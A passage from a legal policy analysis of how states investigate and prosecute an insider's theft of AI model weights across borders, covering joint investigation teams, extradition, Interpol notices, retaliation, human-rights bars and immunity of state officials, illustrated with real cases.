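| EU law: article 13 of the 2000 mutual assistance convention and a 2002 framework decision | EU member states; other countries can take part under a suitable agreement | Any crime | Yes |
| Second Additional Protocol, article 12 (not yet in force) | Parties with no MLA treaty between them, or that choose to use it | Computer crime, and any crime with electronic evidence | Yes |
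| UN Convention, article 48 (not yet in force) | Parties to the Convention | Offences defined in the Convention | The article does not say |

Article 48 is the weakest of these for model theft. It only requires states to consider agreements on joint investigations, though they can set up a team for a single case. Like the Convention's rules on confiscation, it probably doesn't cover an insider who had permission to open the weights.

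Article 12 would suit an insider case better. If the team's agreement does not restrict how evidence is used, the protocol published by the Council of Europe lets team members use it for the team's purpose and to prevent an emergency. They need the consent of the state that provided it to use it in a case about another crime, unless the receiving state's fundamental legal principles require disclosure to protect an accused person.

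A and B can form a joint team without waiting for the protocol. Many older treaties also provide for joint teams, including a 2001 protocol to the Council of Europe's general MLA convention and the EU's agreement with the United States. States can also form one without a treaty if their own laws allow it.

### The record of joint teams

Eurojust's *Joint investigation teams* reports that the agency supported 412 joint teams in 2025, about a third of them new. Drug trafficking and money laundering accounted for the most new teams. None is publicly known to have investigated stolen model weights, so a ransomware case is the closest detailed comparison.

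France, Norway and the United Kingdom set up a team in September 2019 to pursue a group that attacked large companies. Ukraine joined in January 2020, according to Eurojust's *12 cyber criminals targeted for involvement in international ransomware attacks*. In October 2021, more than 50 foreign investigators travelled to Ukraine for an operation against 12 suspects. Police seized electronic devices, five luxury cars and more than $52,000 in cash.

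The investigation continued for another two years. Eurojust's *Ransomware group dismantled in Ukraine in a major international operation* (2023) reports that authorities then arrested the alleged ringleader, detained four other suspects, searched 30 places and seized over a hundred digital devices. This was just over four years after the team began. The authorities believed the group had attacked more than 1,800 victims in 71 countries. The arrests and seizures do not show how well the shared evidence stood up in court.

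The team included Ukraine, where the suspects were, so local authorities could carry out searches and arrests while foreign investigators helped them there. The United States and the Netherlands ran separate investigations from early on, and Germany and Switzerland later did too. Eurojust hosted 12 meetings to coordinate the work. A team of A and B would not include the state where the suspects are, because the engineer and the company are in D.

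A more recent team investigated a service that supplied phone numbers for setting up fake accounts. Authorities from Austria, Estonia, Latvia and Finland arrested seven people, took down five servers and dismantled a system with 40,000 active SIM cards. Eurojust says its support and funding of the team enabled the authorities to work together quickly. Eurojust is describing its own work, but practitioners' evaluations also recommend involving it and agreeing on the scope early.

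Joint teams can be slow to start. Eurojust opened the ransomware case in February 2019, seven months before the first three states set up their team. The *Fifth JITs Evaluation Report* (Riehle, 2025), which summarizes findings from 67 evaluations, lists translation, national approvals and differences between legal systems as causes of delay. States may decide against a team if setting it up would take too long, a key country cannot join or their investigations are at different stages. A should therefore send its preservation request on the first night and use the team for later work.

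### An agreement between A and B

The following terms combine Eurojust's and the Council of Europe's advice with precautions that seem sensible for weights:

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Investigate the copying and receipt of the weights, identified by both states' case numbers |
| Members | Prosecutors and cybercrime investigators from both states, with one contact point each; no intelligence officers |
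| Duration | One year, with extensions by written agreement |
| Earlier evidence | The team may use logs that B preserved before the agreement |
| Logs and customer records | Members share them electronically over a secure system |
| Weights | One encrypted copy stays in B; nobody sends it over a network or runs it outside an agreed test |
| The laboratory | Supplies hashes, log extracts and technical advice; does not hold the recovered copy or attend searches |
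| Other uses | The state that supplied the evidence must consent in writing, unless the law requires disclosure to the defence |
| The defence | Each state attaches its disclosure rules and gives notice before disclosing the other's evidence; a defence expert may repeat the test offline |
| End of the case | Both states destroy their copies after the last appeal and exchange signed records |

The Council of Europe encourages teams to allow evidence to be sent electronically, which makes sense for logs but creates an unnecessary risk for weights. It also recommends defining what visiting officers may do in the other state. For instance, an investigator from A might attend the search in B and suggest which files to look for while B's police operate the computer.

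The laboratory's role needs limits because it is both a victim and a competitor. Private companies often help police with technical work. For example, Bitdefender and Group-IB took part in the KillSec investigation (Reddick, 2026, *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader*). But the server in B may also hold files from other AI developers. If the laboratory's engineers searched the disk, those developers could reasonably object, and the defence could argue that the laboratory had influenced the evidence.

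C could help without joining the team. Eurojust describes the spontaneous exchange of information at coordination meetings as a possible alternative to participation. If C's law allowed it, C's prosecutor could attend such a meeting and tell A that the weights went on to D.

### When a partner wants the model

If state A asks state B to help investigate a theft, B may want the model for its own intelligence agency or companies. Legal conditions offer limited protection, because A might never find out that someone in B had copied a disk containing the model. Withholding the original does not help if B has already seized an intact stolen copy. A's best precautions are to ask B to encrypt that copy immediately and to give B nothing more revealing than hashes and log extracts.

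A should not send the original weights to D. D may be just as suspicious of A, since an accusation of theft would be a convenient way to inspect a foreign company's model. An expert in a country both trust could compare the two models. If they cannot agree on an expert, A may have to rely on testing the suspected copy's answers, which is weaker evidence.

Suppose A's intelligence agency intercepts a message that names the company in D, but A cannot reveal the interception in court. Investigators can use the message as a lead to look for bank records or emails that prove the same point. When prosecutors hide the original source, critics call this "parallel construction" and object that the defence cannot challenge whether the interception was lawful. Prosecutors should disclose the source to the judge privately and let the judge decide what the defence needs. They should also keep the message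 out of the joint team's files, since B's disclosure rules might apply to it there. If investigators find no other evidence, A may have to abandon the charge.

A laboratory may hesitate to report a theft because it fears that a trial will expose its security or alarm its investors. Section 1835 partly addresses this fear in the United States by providing that giving information to prosecutors or the court in a trade-secret case does not waive the owner's protection. No rule can keep a public prosecution from drawing attention to the theft, but the first call to police need not reveal how the model works. A preservation request can rely on the destination address, time and size of the transfer, and the laboratory can negotiate access to the weights later.

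## Can an insider who has left the country be extradited?

State A's best chance of having the engineer arrested is during the stopover in State B, which has a treaty with A and no duty to protect a citizen of State D. Once the engineer is home, D may refuse to surrender one of its own nationals. A may then have to wait for the engineer to travel again.

### From arrest to surrender

A first needs an arrest warrant from one of its own judges. It can then ask B for a provisional arrest, which keeps the suspect in B while A prepares a full extradition request. At this stage a judge may see only a summary of the evidence, as in a US drug-trafficking case described by Canadian Lawyer, a legal magazine. In some states the request needs another approval before it reaches a judge. Canada's Extradition Act, for example, requires the justice minister to approve it. Because A has only a few hours,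 its prosecutors should call B's justice ministry and B's 24/7 contact at the same time.

The full request sets out the facts, offences and penalties. It must usually arrive within a fixed time after the arrest, and it can fail if it is late. The British Columbia Supreme Court refused to extradite a man accused of selling fentanyl to two US Navy sailors because an administrative error made the US documents miss a 60-day deadline (CTV News, *B.C. judge rejects extradition of man accused of selling drugs*). Such refusals of US requests are unusual in Canada. Observers called it a rare move when a court in the same province refused another in June 2025 (Burns, 2025, *B.C. court denies U.S. extradition request in ‘Silk Road’ drug case*).

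A court in B then checks that the police have the right person, that the offence is extraditable and that both states punish the conduct. Some courts also examine the evidence. In Canada, an official document called the authority to proceed names the matching Canadian offence, and the judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial on it. The court in Canadian Lawyer's *United States of America v. Bautista* held that this document, not the foreign indictment, sets the scope of the hearing. European states often require less evidence from one another. Britain's *European Convention on Extradition Order 2001*, made under an act that Parliament has since replaced, did not require other convention states to prove that there was a case to answer.

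If the court approves, a minister usually makes the final decision and can ask for assurances, for instance that A will not seek the death penalty. Between EU members, the European arrest warrant leaves the final decision to judges, who normally make it within 60 days of the arrest.

Elsewhere a contested case can take years. *USA v. San Diego* (2026), published by the UK Judiciary, concerns a man wanted over bombings in California in 2003. The United States made its full request on December 19, 2024, the British government certified it within a month, and the judge ruled on February 6, 2026. A challenge to the minister's decision adds more time. Australian police arrested Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot accused of training Chinese military pilots, in October 2022. In *Duggan v Attorney General of Australia*, Stellios (2026) did not rule on the decision to surrender him until April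 2026.

B must also keep the engineer from fleeing in the meantime. Reuters (2017) reported that Alexsey Belan, whom the United States later charged over the theft of Yahoo users' data, was arrested in Europe in 2013 but escaped to Russia. A should therefore ask B to oppose bail, and should give B evidence of the engineer's onward ticket.

### A routine case between allies

On October 28, 2026, Canada surrendered Ryan Roach to the United States. Prosecutors accuse him and another Canadian, Mathiew Stubbings, of breaking into university supercomputers to mine cryptocurrency. Like the engineer in the example, the two men allegedly rented servers abroad under false names.

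Roach said that he learned of the hacking only after it had begun and that Stubbings had access to the servers. According to MacLean (2026), in *A Saskatoon man is being held in a U.S. jail awaiting trial*, the judge noted that Stubbings appeared to be the principal actor but still approved Roach's extradition. This is normal because an extradition judge in Canada decides whether the evidence justifies a trial and leaves guilt to the foreign court.

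The judge made the order on May 7, according to CBC News' *Sask. man ordered for extradition to U.S. over university hacking* (2026), so the surrender took nearly six more months. *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the alleged hacking ended in late 2019 and that a US grand jury indicted the men in April 2022. Stubbings is still contesting extradition in Ontario. If the engineer's case took as long, the trial would begin about seven years after the theft.

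Extradition can take much less time if the suspect does not fight it. Connor Moucka, another Canadian, consented to surrender in March 2025, five months after his arrest over a large data theft, CTV News reported. He had pleaded guilty by August 2026, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*.

### What the two conventions make extraditable

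Article 24 of the Budapest Convention covers extradition for the offences in articles 2 to 11 if both states punish them with a maximum of at least one year in prison. Parties must treat these offences as extraditable under any extradition treaty they have with one another. A party that extradites only under a treaty may use the Convention as that treaty, but does not have to. The United States does not, and said in a declaration printed with the Convention that it would continue to rely on bilateral extradition treaties.

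In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 37 of the UN Convention works in much the same way for the Convention's own offences. It sets no minimum sentence for extradition and leaves that to national law or another treaty. A state that extradites only under a treaty must declare whether it will accept the Convention as one. Azerbaijan accepts it for all parties, and Viet Nam accepts it only for parties that do the same. Qatar, the only other state to have ratified the Convention, had made no declaration on extradition by July 2026.

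Both articles leave out trade-secret theft, the main charge against the engineer. The UN Convention's wider duties for serious crimes cover only electronic evidence, not extradition. Article 37 lets a state add some related offences to a request, but only those whose sentences are too short to qualify on their own. Trade-secret theft carries ten years in the example, so this provision does not apply.

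If the engineer deleted access logs, A could instead request extradition for data interference, but extradition on that charge would not allow A to try the engineer for taking the weights.

For the main charge, A therefore needs a bilateral extradition treaty or a request under B's own law. Modern bilateral treaties usually cover any conduct that both states punish with more than a year in prison, which would include most trade-secret theft. Older ones list offences by name, so A's justice ministry should check whether trade-secret theft is listed before a theft happens.

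### Su Bin, Yanjun Xu and Xu Zewei

No state is publicly known to have extradited anyone for stealing model weights. The closest cases involve three Chinese men whom the United States accused of stealing technology or research with help from the Chinese state. Police arrested all three outside China.

| | Su Bin | Yanjun Xu | Xu Zewei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Canada, summer 2014 | Belgium, April 1, 2018 | Italy, July 3, 2025 |
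| Charges | Hacking, trade-secret theft, exporting military data | Economic espionage and trade-secret theft | Wire fraud, hacking, identity theft |
| Response | Contested extradition, then waived it | Denied the charges at trial | Says police detained the wrong man |
| Arrest to surrender | About 19 months | About six months | Almost ten months |
| Result | Pleaded guilty; 46 months in prison | Convicted in 2021; 20 years; exchanged in 2024 | Pleaded not guilty in April 2026 |

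Su ran an aviation business and told two hackers in China which people and files to target at US defence companies. They took data on military aircraft, including the C-17 transport plane. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to hack and to export controlled data, so no US jury had to decide what counted as a trade secret.

Yanjun Xu was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who recruited employees of foreign aviation companies. An engineer at GE Aviation, working with the FBI, agreed to meet him in Belgium, where police arrested Xu. Belgium extradited him to the United States on four counts, two of them for economic espionage, so an extradition request that includes an economic espionage charge can succeed even against an intelligence officer.

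US prosecutors allege that state security officers in Shanghai directed Xu Zewei to steal COVID-19 research and that he reported back to them, but none of the nine counts against him is an espionage offence (U.S. Justice Department, *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*). Italian police arrested him in Milan as he left a plane from China (U.S. Justice Department, *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*), and the court in Texas unsealed the indictment only after the arrest. Italy extradited him on April 25, 2026. He denied the charges at his first hearings (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*).

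Montenegro handled a similar case faster. Its police and the FBI arrested Amir Barati, an Iranian-Turkish dual national, in June 2026 (Reuters, 2026), and Montenegro had extradited him by October 1. The charges include computer fraud, hacking and identity theft. Police allege that data stolen from US universities benefited Iran's Revolutionary Guards (Milic, 2026, *Iranian national extradited to US by Montenegro over alleged $3.4B cyberattack case*).

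These cases overstate A's chances because the suspects travelled to countries willing to arrest them. Xu Zewei's co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still at large in April 2026. FDD (2026) called it rare for a Chinese hacker to appear before a US court.

### Trade-secret theft or espionage?

An extradition request for the engineer is more likely to succeed on a trade-secret charge than on an espionage charge, for the same reasons as in a request for evidence. An espionage charge also invites the argument that the offence is political. If the engineer got past a barrier, a charge of illegal access is even more likely to succeed, because both conventions make it an extraditable offence.

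But A has to choose before it sends the request, because speciality would limit the trial to the offences for which B granted surrender. The US Supreme Court applied that rule in *United States v. Rauscher* (1886). Britain had surrendered a ship's officer on a charge of murdering a crew member, and the Court held that US prosecutors could not then try him, as they had, for cruel punishment of the same man.

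Speciality has exceptions. B can consent to a further charge, and the protection usually ends if the person stays in A for a set time after being free to leave (45 days under the European Convention on Extradition). In Canada, a suspect who waives extradition, rather than only consenting to surrender, also gives up the protection.

The requesting country could list trade-secret theft first and economic espionage as a separate count, so that the other country can grant extradition on one and refuse it on the other. The espionage count could make the whole case look political, so the requesting country should include it only with strong evidence from the time of the copying. Prosecutors lacked such evidence in the Ding case.

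### The engineer in B, C or D

**During the stopover in B**, timing is the main obstacle. The laboratory may not notice the theft until 12 hours after the upload began, and by then the engineer may have left. Citizenship of D gives the engineer no right to avoid extradition from B. However, D could request the engineer's extradition itself on another charge.

Russia made a competing request for Yevgeniy Nikulin after Czech police arrested him in 2016 at the request of the United States, which accused him of hacking LinkedIn and other companies. Its request cited an alleged theft of a few thousand dollars from an online account. The Czech Republic extradited him to the United States in March 2018, about 18 months after the arrest. The Budapest Convention has no rule for choosing between competing requests, so B would have to decide under its own law and any treaty it has with D.

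**If the engineer goes to C**, A has no cybercrime treaty to use. C may still extradite if its law allows surrender without a treaty, usually in return for a promise that A would do the same. C might instead deport the engineer to A for breaking immigration rules, which is quicker but legally risky. In *Bozano v. France* (1986), French police had forced a wanted Italian across the border into Switzerland after a French court refused to extradite him to Italy. The European Court of Human Rights found that this was a disguised extradition and that his detention was unlawful.

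Once the engineer is in D, the engineer's nationality matters most. China's extradition law and Russia's constitution forbid the surrender of nationals. Germany's constitution permits their surrender only to EU states and international courts. Britain and the United States surrender their own citizens, and the Netherlands does so if the requesting state agrees to return them to serve the sentence. Article 37 of the UN Convention allows this arrangement.

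US prosecutors accuse Weibao Wang, a former Apple employee, of stealing source code for the company's self-driving systems. When agents searched his California home in June 2018, he told them he had no travel plans. That night he flew to Guangzhou on a one-way ticket. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and he is not publicly known to have returned.

Both conventions try to prevent nationality from becoming complete protection. If a state refuses to surrender a suspect solely because of nationality, and the requesting state asks for a prosecution, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors. This is the duty to extradite or prosecute. The Council of Europe's comparison of the two texts shows some differences:

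| | Budapest Convention, article 24 | UN Convention, article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for refusal that trigger the duty | Nationality, or the requested state's own claim to jurisdiction | Nationality only |
| Speed | No express time limit | "Without undue delay" |
| Afterwards | Report the final outcome | Cooperate on evidence and procedure |

Neither convention guarantees a trial. Prosecutors must treat the case as they would a comparable domestic one, so they can drop it if it is weak. In the example, the duty does not apply because A and D have neither convention in common. Even if they had one in common, the duty would not cover trade-secret theft.

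D could still prosecute voluntarily. A would then have to decide how much evidence to send to a state whose intelligence agency may have ordered the theft. An acquittal in D might also make another country less willing to arrest the engineer later, since many extradition laws protect people from a second trial for the same conduct. If A doubts that D would prosecute honestly, it may do better to keep the charges sealed and wait, because an engineer who does not know about the warrant is more likely to travel outside D.

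### Interpol notices

A can seek a red notice for the engineer through Interpol, which police forces in 196 countries use to exchange information. A red notice asks police worldwide to find a person and detain them provisionally so that the issuing state can request extradition. It is not an international arrest warrant, so its effect varies by country. Some states will arrest someone based on a notice alone, while others, including the United States, need a treaty request and a warrant from their own courts.

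Interpol's constitution forbids it to intervene in political, military, religious or racial matters. Its lawyers review requests for notices to determine whether the political element of a case outweighs the ordinary crime. In its published practice, Interpol treats espionage as a purely political offence. An economic espionage charge is harder to classify because it involves both a company's secrets and a foreign government. Interpol is therefore less likely to reject a notice based on trade-secret theft or hacking.

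The offence must normally carry at least two years in prison, and the rules exclude most cases that arise from private disputes. A laboratory's dispute with a departing employee could be excluded unless A shows that the police have found evidence of a serious crime.

A red notice could also warn the engineer, because D's police belong to Interpol too. Instead, A can send a diffusion, a request that goes only to the countries it selects. For the stopover, A should send a diffusion to B and immediately follow it with a formal request. Article 37 of the UN Convention also allows a party to send an urgent arrest request through Interpol, though the other state decides whether to act on it.

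### Retaliation

B may hesitate for reasons unrelated to law. On December 1, 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, while she changed planes in Vancouver. The United States wanted her for allegedly misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Nine days later, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and accused them of endangering national security.

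Meng's lawyers argued that the conduct was not a crime in Canada, that officers had violated her rights at the airport and that President Trump had turned the case into a bargaining chip. A judge rejected the first argument in May 2020, because lying to a bank is fraud in Canada too. The court never ruled on the extradition itself. In September 2021, Meng accepted an agreement with US prosecutors that suspended the charges, and flew home. China released both Canadians the same day.

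China denied that the cases were connected, but the timing of when they began and ended makes this hard to believe. In an earlier episode, China detained Kevin and Julia Garratt, a Canadian couple who ran a café near the North Korean border, a few weeks after Su Bin's arrest in 2014. It convicted Kevin Garratt of spying and deported him in September 2016, two months after a US court sentenced Su.

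In both cases Canada faced retaliation for acting on a US request. If A asks B to arrest the engineer, B's citizens in D may be in more danger than A's. B should know before the arrest that D's intelligence agency may be involved, so that B can warn its diplomats and companies. Retaliation is not inevitable, and it is much less clear that Belgium or Italy suffered any for surrendering the two Xus.

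Even a convicted defendant may not serve the full sentence. In November 2024, the United States released Yanjun Xu in an exchange that freed three Americans from Chinese prisons. He had served less than seven years of a 20-year sentence, counting from his arrest. Such exchanges bring prisoners home, but they also give a government a reason to detain foreigners when it wants one of its own people back.

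### Human-rights bars

In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not send a murder suspect to Virginia if he would face years on death row there. States bound by the court's judgments must refuse extradition if the person would face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment, although reliable assurances can remove that risk. Britain surrendered Soering after prosecutors agreed not to seek the death penalty.

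Detention conditions in the requesting state can prevent extradition. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights held that extraditing a fraud suspect to China would expose him to a real risk of ill-treatment, given what it knew about detention there. If an engineer suspected of stealing a model from a Chinese laboratory fled to Europe, extradition to China would therefore be unlikely, however strong the evidence.

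Requests between allies can fail on these grounds too. In 2018, the English High Court refused to extradite Lauri Love, whom the United States accused of hacking government agencies. The court found that extradition would be oppressive because of his physical and mental health, and that Britain was a more suitable place for any trial. If B's law is similar, A could offer medical care or let the engineer serve the sentence elsewhere.

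Under the UN Convention, a state may refuse extradition, as it may refuse MLA, if it has good reason to believe that the request is meant to persecute someone. Article 37 lists nationality among the forbidden motives. An engineer from D could claim that A suspects its foreign staff because of their nationality. A's best answer is transfer logs that point to one account, because that evidence does not depend on the owner's nationality.

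### Thief, whistleblower or former employee?

An engineer accused of copying the weights might claim to have been exposing a danger, or to have taken only experience to a new job. Extradition courts are poorly equipped to judge such claims. As in Roach's case, they may have to leave an innocent explanation for trial unless it means that the conduct would not be a crime in the requested state.

Hervé Falciani, a computer specialist, copied client data from HSBC's private bank in Geneva and took it to France, where the authorities used it to pursue tax evaders. Switzerland accused him of first trying to sell the data. Spanish police arrested him in 2012, but Spain's National Court refused to extradite him in 2013 because his conduct would not have been a crime in Spain. A Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage in his absence in 2015. Spain arrested him again in 2018 and again refused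 to extradite him.

Falciani's case suggests that what the data reveals, and who receives it, can matter as much as the copying. For model weights, a court might look at the following facts, though no court has yet applied them to a model:

| Evidence | Theft | Whistleblowing | Changing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What left the laboratory | Complete weights | Test results, warnings, internal messages | Skills and general knowledge |
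| Recipient | A rival company or a hidden server | A regulator, lawyer or journalist | A new employer |
| Method | False names, deleted logs | Secrecy to avoid reprisals | No transfer of files |
| Benefit | Payment or a promised position | Usually none, though some regulators pay rewards | An ordinary salary |

Secrecy alone proves little, since a whistleblower may also act in secret for fear of the employer. The choice of files is better evidence. Someone who wants to show that a laboratory ignored a dangerous test result needs the result and the messages about it. They would seldom need a terabyte of model weights, and would have even less need for a copy on a rented server in C.

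National laws protect some disclosures. In the United States, a person may reveal a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This protection does not clearly cover disclosures to a foreign regulator. The EU's trade-secrets directive does not limit employees' use of experience and skills they acquired honestly in their normal work, and it denies employers a civil remedy against some disclosures in the public interest. None of these protections would cover an engineer who took the whole model to a competitor.

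B should be most careful when A's evidence comes mainly from the laboratory, which may want to frighten other staff out of leaving. B can ask whether A's police checked the logs themselves, whether the engineer had already complained about safety, and what the new employer received. If the answers show only that the engineer joined a competitor, the conduct doesn't match any crime under B's law, and B should release the engineer.

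## What happens when the suspected thief is a state agency?

If State D's intelligence agency took the model, or recruited the engineer to take it, State A has to ask D to investigate its own government. D will probably refuse. In the example, D has no treaty with A, so it needs no legal ground to refuse. Even if the two states shared one of the treaties discussed so far, D could find a ground for refusal in it, and A would have few ways to challenge the decision.

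### The grounds for refusal

The table compares article 27 of the Budapest Convention, article 40 of the UN Convention and article 3 of the US–China agreement, along with related rules from the same treaties. Where two states have their own MLA treaty, that treaty's grounds for refusing assistance normally replace those in article 27.

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention | US–China agreement |
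|---|---|---|---|
| Political offence | The requested state considers the offence political, or connected with a political offence | Not listed | The offence is political, or the request is "politically motivated" |
| Essential interests | The requested state considers that helping is likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests | The same | Helping would harm those interests or "important public policy" |
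| Conflict with domestic law | Any ground for refusal in the requested state's own law | Its authorities could not lawfully do the same in a similar case at home, or its MLA law rules out the help | Helping would breach its constitution |
| Persecution | Not listed | Substantial grounds to believe the request aims to punish someone for, say, nationality or political opinions | Much the same |
| Unpublished government records | No special rule | Entirely at the requested state's discretion | Entirely at the requested state's discretion |
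| Before refusing | Consider partial or conditional help | Consult the requesting state on conditions | Consult the requesting state on conditions |
| Reasons | Required | Required | Required |

Espionage is the standard example of a political offence, because it is directed against a state and may have no private victim. Even close allies sometimes refuse extradition for political offences. In 1998 a Paris court refused to extradite David Shayler, a former officer of Britain's security service MI5, because it considered his disclosure of secrets political.

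The requesting state can partly avoid the political offence ground for refusal by charging trade-secret theft, because the victim is then a company. The requested state could still refuse under the Council of Europe convention by calling the theft "connected with" espionage. The UN Convention drops political offences from its list of grounds for refusal, but a state that wants to protect its spies has little need for that ground.

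The essential interests clause is more useful to D because it depends on the consequences of giving assistance, whatever the charge. A search for the weights could expose the agency's staff, its methods, and operations unrelated to AI. D could therefore object even if its agency had never accessed the model.

The wording also favours D. Under both conventions, the requested state can refuse if it "considers" harm likely. The US–China agreement's wording is stricter, because helping must actually be harmful for a state to refuse on this ground. But its article 22, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, sends any dispute the central authorities cannot settle to diplomatic channels, so no judge would decide whether the harm was real.

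The third obstacle is conflict with domestic law. Suppose D's police have no power to search an intelligence agency, even in a domestic theft case. Under the UN Convention, D could refuse A's request for such a search on that ground.

D could use the same grounds to refuse to preserve the evidence, which might then be lost. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, a state may refuse to preserve data, or to disclose quickly which service provider passed it on, for only some of the reasons in the table, but these include essential interests and the limits on its authorities' powers at home.

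### Djibouti v. France

The International Court of Justice has examined a refusal of this kind. Bernard Borrel, a French judge advising Djibouti's justice ministry, died in Djibouti in 1995. In November 2004 a Djiboutian judge opened a murder investigation and asked France for its 35-volume file on the death. The request relied on a 1986 MLA treaty between the two countries.

In January 2005 a senior official in France's justice ministry told Djibouti's ambassador that steps were under way to send a copy of the file by the end of February. Twelve days later the investigating judge refused. The file contained intelligence documents that ministries had declassified for the French investigation, and the judge wrote that sending it would compromise "the fundamental interests of the country and the security of its agents".

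France did not pass on this explanation. Its ambassador told Djibouti only that France was "not in a position to comply". According to the International Court of Justice's *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), Djibouti learned the judge's reasons in July 2007 from the papers France filed in the case.

The court held that the treaty gave France very considerable discretion but that France had to use it in good faith. The judges therefore checked whether the right authority under French law had made the decision and whether its reasons were of a kind the treaty allowed. They found that both were true, so France had not breached its duty to assist.

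They reached this conclusion without seeing the file. They noted, however, that the investigating judge had not explained why France couldn't send it with some documents removed. France argued in court that the intelligence appeared throughout the file.

Djibouti won on one point, because the treaty required reasons for any refusal and France had given none. The International Court of Justice said that merely citing the essential interests clause would not have been enough, because "some brief further explanation was called for". An explanation, it said, helps the requested state show its good faith and may help the requesting state rewrite the request to avoid the problem. But France's failure to give reasons did not cancel its right to refuse, and the only remedy was the court's statement that France had broken the rule.

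Djibouti made two other arguments that A might want to use, and both failed. The first was that France should comply because Djibouti had carried out French requests in the past, but each request had to be judged on its own terms. The second was that the January letter was a binding promise to release the file, but under French law the official who sent it had no power to do so.

The judgment does give A a reason to divide its request into parts. A could ask separately for the company's hosting records, its training records and a copy of its model, and leave out the agency's files. It would then be harder for D to claim in good faith that every item would endanger national security. D would also have to start its legal procedure before refusing, although it need not guarantee the result.

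These limits are hard to enforce. France agreed to let the court hear this case. The International Court of Justice's *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), a summary of the judgment, records that under the procedure Djibouti used, the court could not have acted without that consent. A state protecting its own intelligence agency has little reason to agree.

### Can A's courts try D's spies?

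If an officer of D's agency is in A's custody, D might claim functional immunity, on the grounds that an official act is the state's act and a foreign court should not punish the individual who carried it out. Functional immunity covers only official acts, unlike the personal immunity of a serving president, but it continues after the official leaves the job.

The rule has never fitted secret operations well. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into New York and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying Canadian rebels. New York later arrested a Canadian, Alexander McLeod, for murder in the raid. Britain said it had ordered the attack, and the US Secretary of State agreed that McLeod should not be held personally responsible. New York tried him anyway, and a jury acquitted him in 1841.

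More recent cases weigh against immunity when agents commit crimes on another state's soil without its consent. New Zealand imprisoned two French agents for their part in sinking the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, even after France admitted that they had acted under orders. In 2011 the English High Court rejected a claim of functional immunity by Khurts Bat, a Mongolian official accused of taking part in a kidnapping in Germany, and allowed his extradition there. That decision would help B if A asked it to surrender an officer of D who had worked inside A.

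States also regularly prosecute foreign spies they catch at home, and the spies' governments seldom claim immunity for them. These governments may accept that the spies have no immunity, or they may stay silent because claiming it would mean admitting the operation. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence of a legal rule than it first appears.

The International Court of Justice made this consequence explicit in *Djibouti v. France*. France had summoned Djibouti's public prosecutor and its head of national security over alleged pressure on witnesses. Djibouti told the court that they had functional immunity, but it had never told the French authorities that the acts were its own. The court rejected the claim and added that a state asking a foreign court to stop a case because of such immunity assumes responsibility for any internationally wrongful act its officials committed. D therefore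 could not claim immunity for the thief while denying any part in the theft.

The case is harder if the officer hacks the laboratory from D. A would argue that the crime took place on its territory, because the computers are there. D would reply that the exception to immunity covers only agents who physically enter another country. No international court has settled the question. Immunity did not prevent the conviction of Yanjun Xu, who ran much of his operation from China.

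The engineer probably has a weaker claim than the officer. D would have to say that a laboratory employee was exercising a state function when copying the files, and few governments would want to say so publicly.

### The draft articles of 2026

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that helps develop and codify international law, has worked on officials' immunity for nearly 20 years. It adopted draft articles on second reading on May 15, 2026, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026). The articles remove functional immunity for nine crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture, enforced disappearance, aggression, slavery and the slave trade.

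The list does not include espionage, but that omission does not make spies immune. The International Law Commission's 2022 commentary named espionage among the crimes for which officials have no functional immunity when they commit them on another state's territory without its consent. According to a record of the Commission's debate, the special rapporteur, who leads work on the topic, agreed in 2025 that the new commentary should make clearer that immunity does not cover crimes officials commit in the prosecuting state's territory. Neither statement clearly covers the officer who never left D.

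The procedural articles, which Fife (2026) explained as chair of the drafting committee in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, could matter sooner. A would normally have to notify D before starting proceedings against one of D's officials, but could wait if notice would endanger a confidential investigation or the proper conduct of the case. Once A had the official in custody, it would have to tell D immediately.

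The committee considered adding the rule from *Djibouti v. France* that claiming immunity means accepting responsibility. It decided against this because members disagreed about how the rule fits with the law of state responsibility, and because states would have had no chance to comment. Fife also reports that the committee left the commentary to explain whether a state that receives an extradition request has the same duties as the state holding the trial. The answer could determine whether B must tell D about an arrest.

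Draft articles do not bind states unless they reflect customary law or states turn them into a treaty. The list of exceptions is especially contested. Völkerrechtsblog argues that too few states have supported it in practice, and the Commission had to vote on it in April instead of adopting it by consensus. The commentary was still unfinished in late July.

### Estonia's request to Russia

In April and May 2007, floods of internet traffic overwhelmed the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers. The attacks began after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Some of the traffic came from addresses in Russia, although attackers can control other people's computers from anywhere.

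Estonia had joined the Budapest Convention but Russia had not, so on May 10 Estonian prosecutors asked for help under a 1993 treaty between the two countries. Russia refused in June, saying the treaty did not cover the investigative steps Estonia wanted. It did not argue that the matter was political or that its security was at stake.

Russia avoided commenting on who was responsible by reading the treaty narrowly. A should therefore draft its request in the treaty's terms and, wherever it can, describe tracing a server as ordinary records collection.

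Without Russia's help, Estonia convicted only one person, a student living in Estonia, whom a court fined about $1,600. Estonia's defence minister said later in 2007 that he could not be certain the Russian government had directed the attacks. In 2009 a member of a pro-Kremlin youth movement said that he and some friends had taken part, but that did not prove the government had ordered the attacks.

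### The indictment of five Chinese officers

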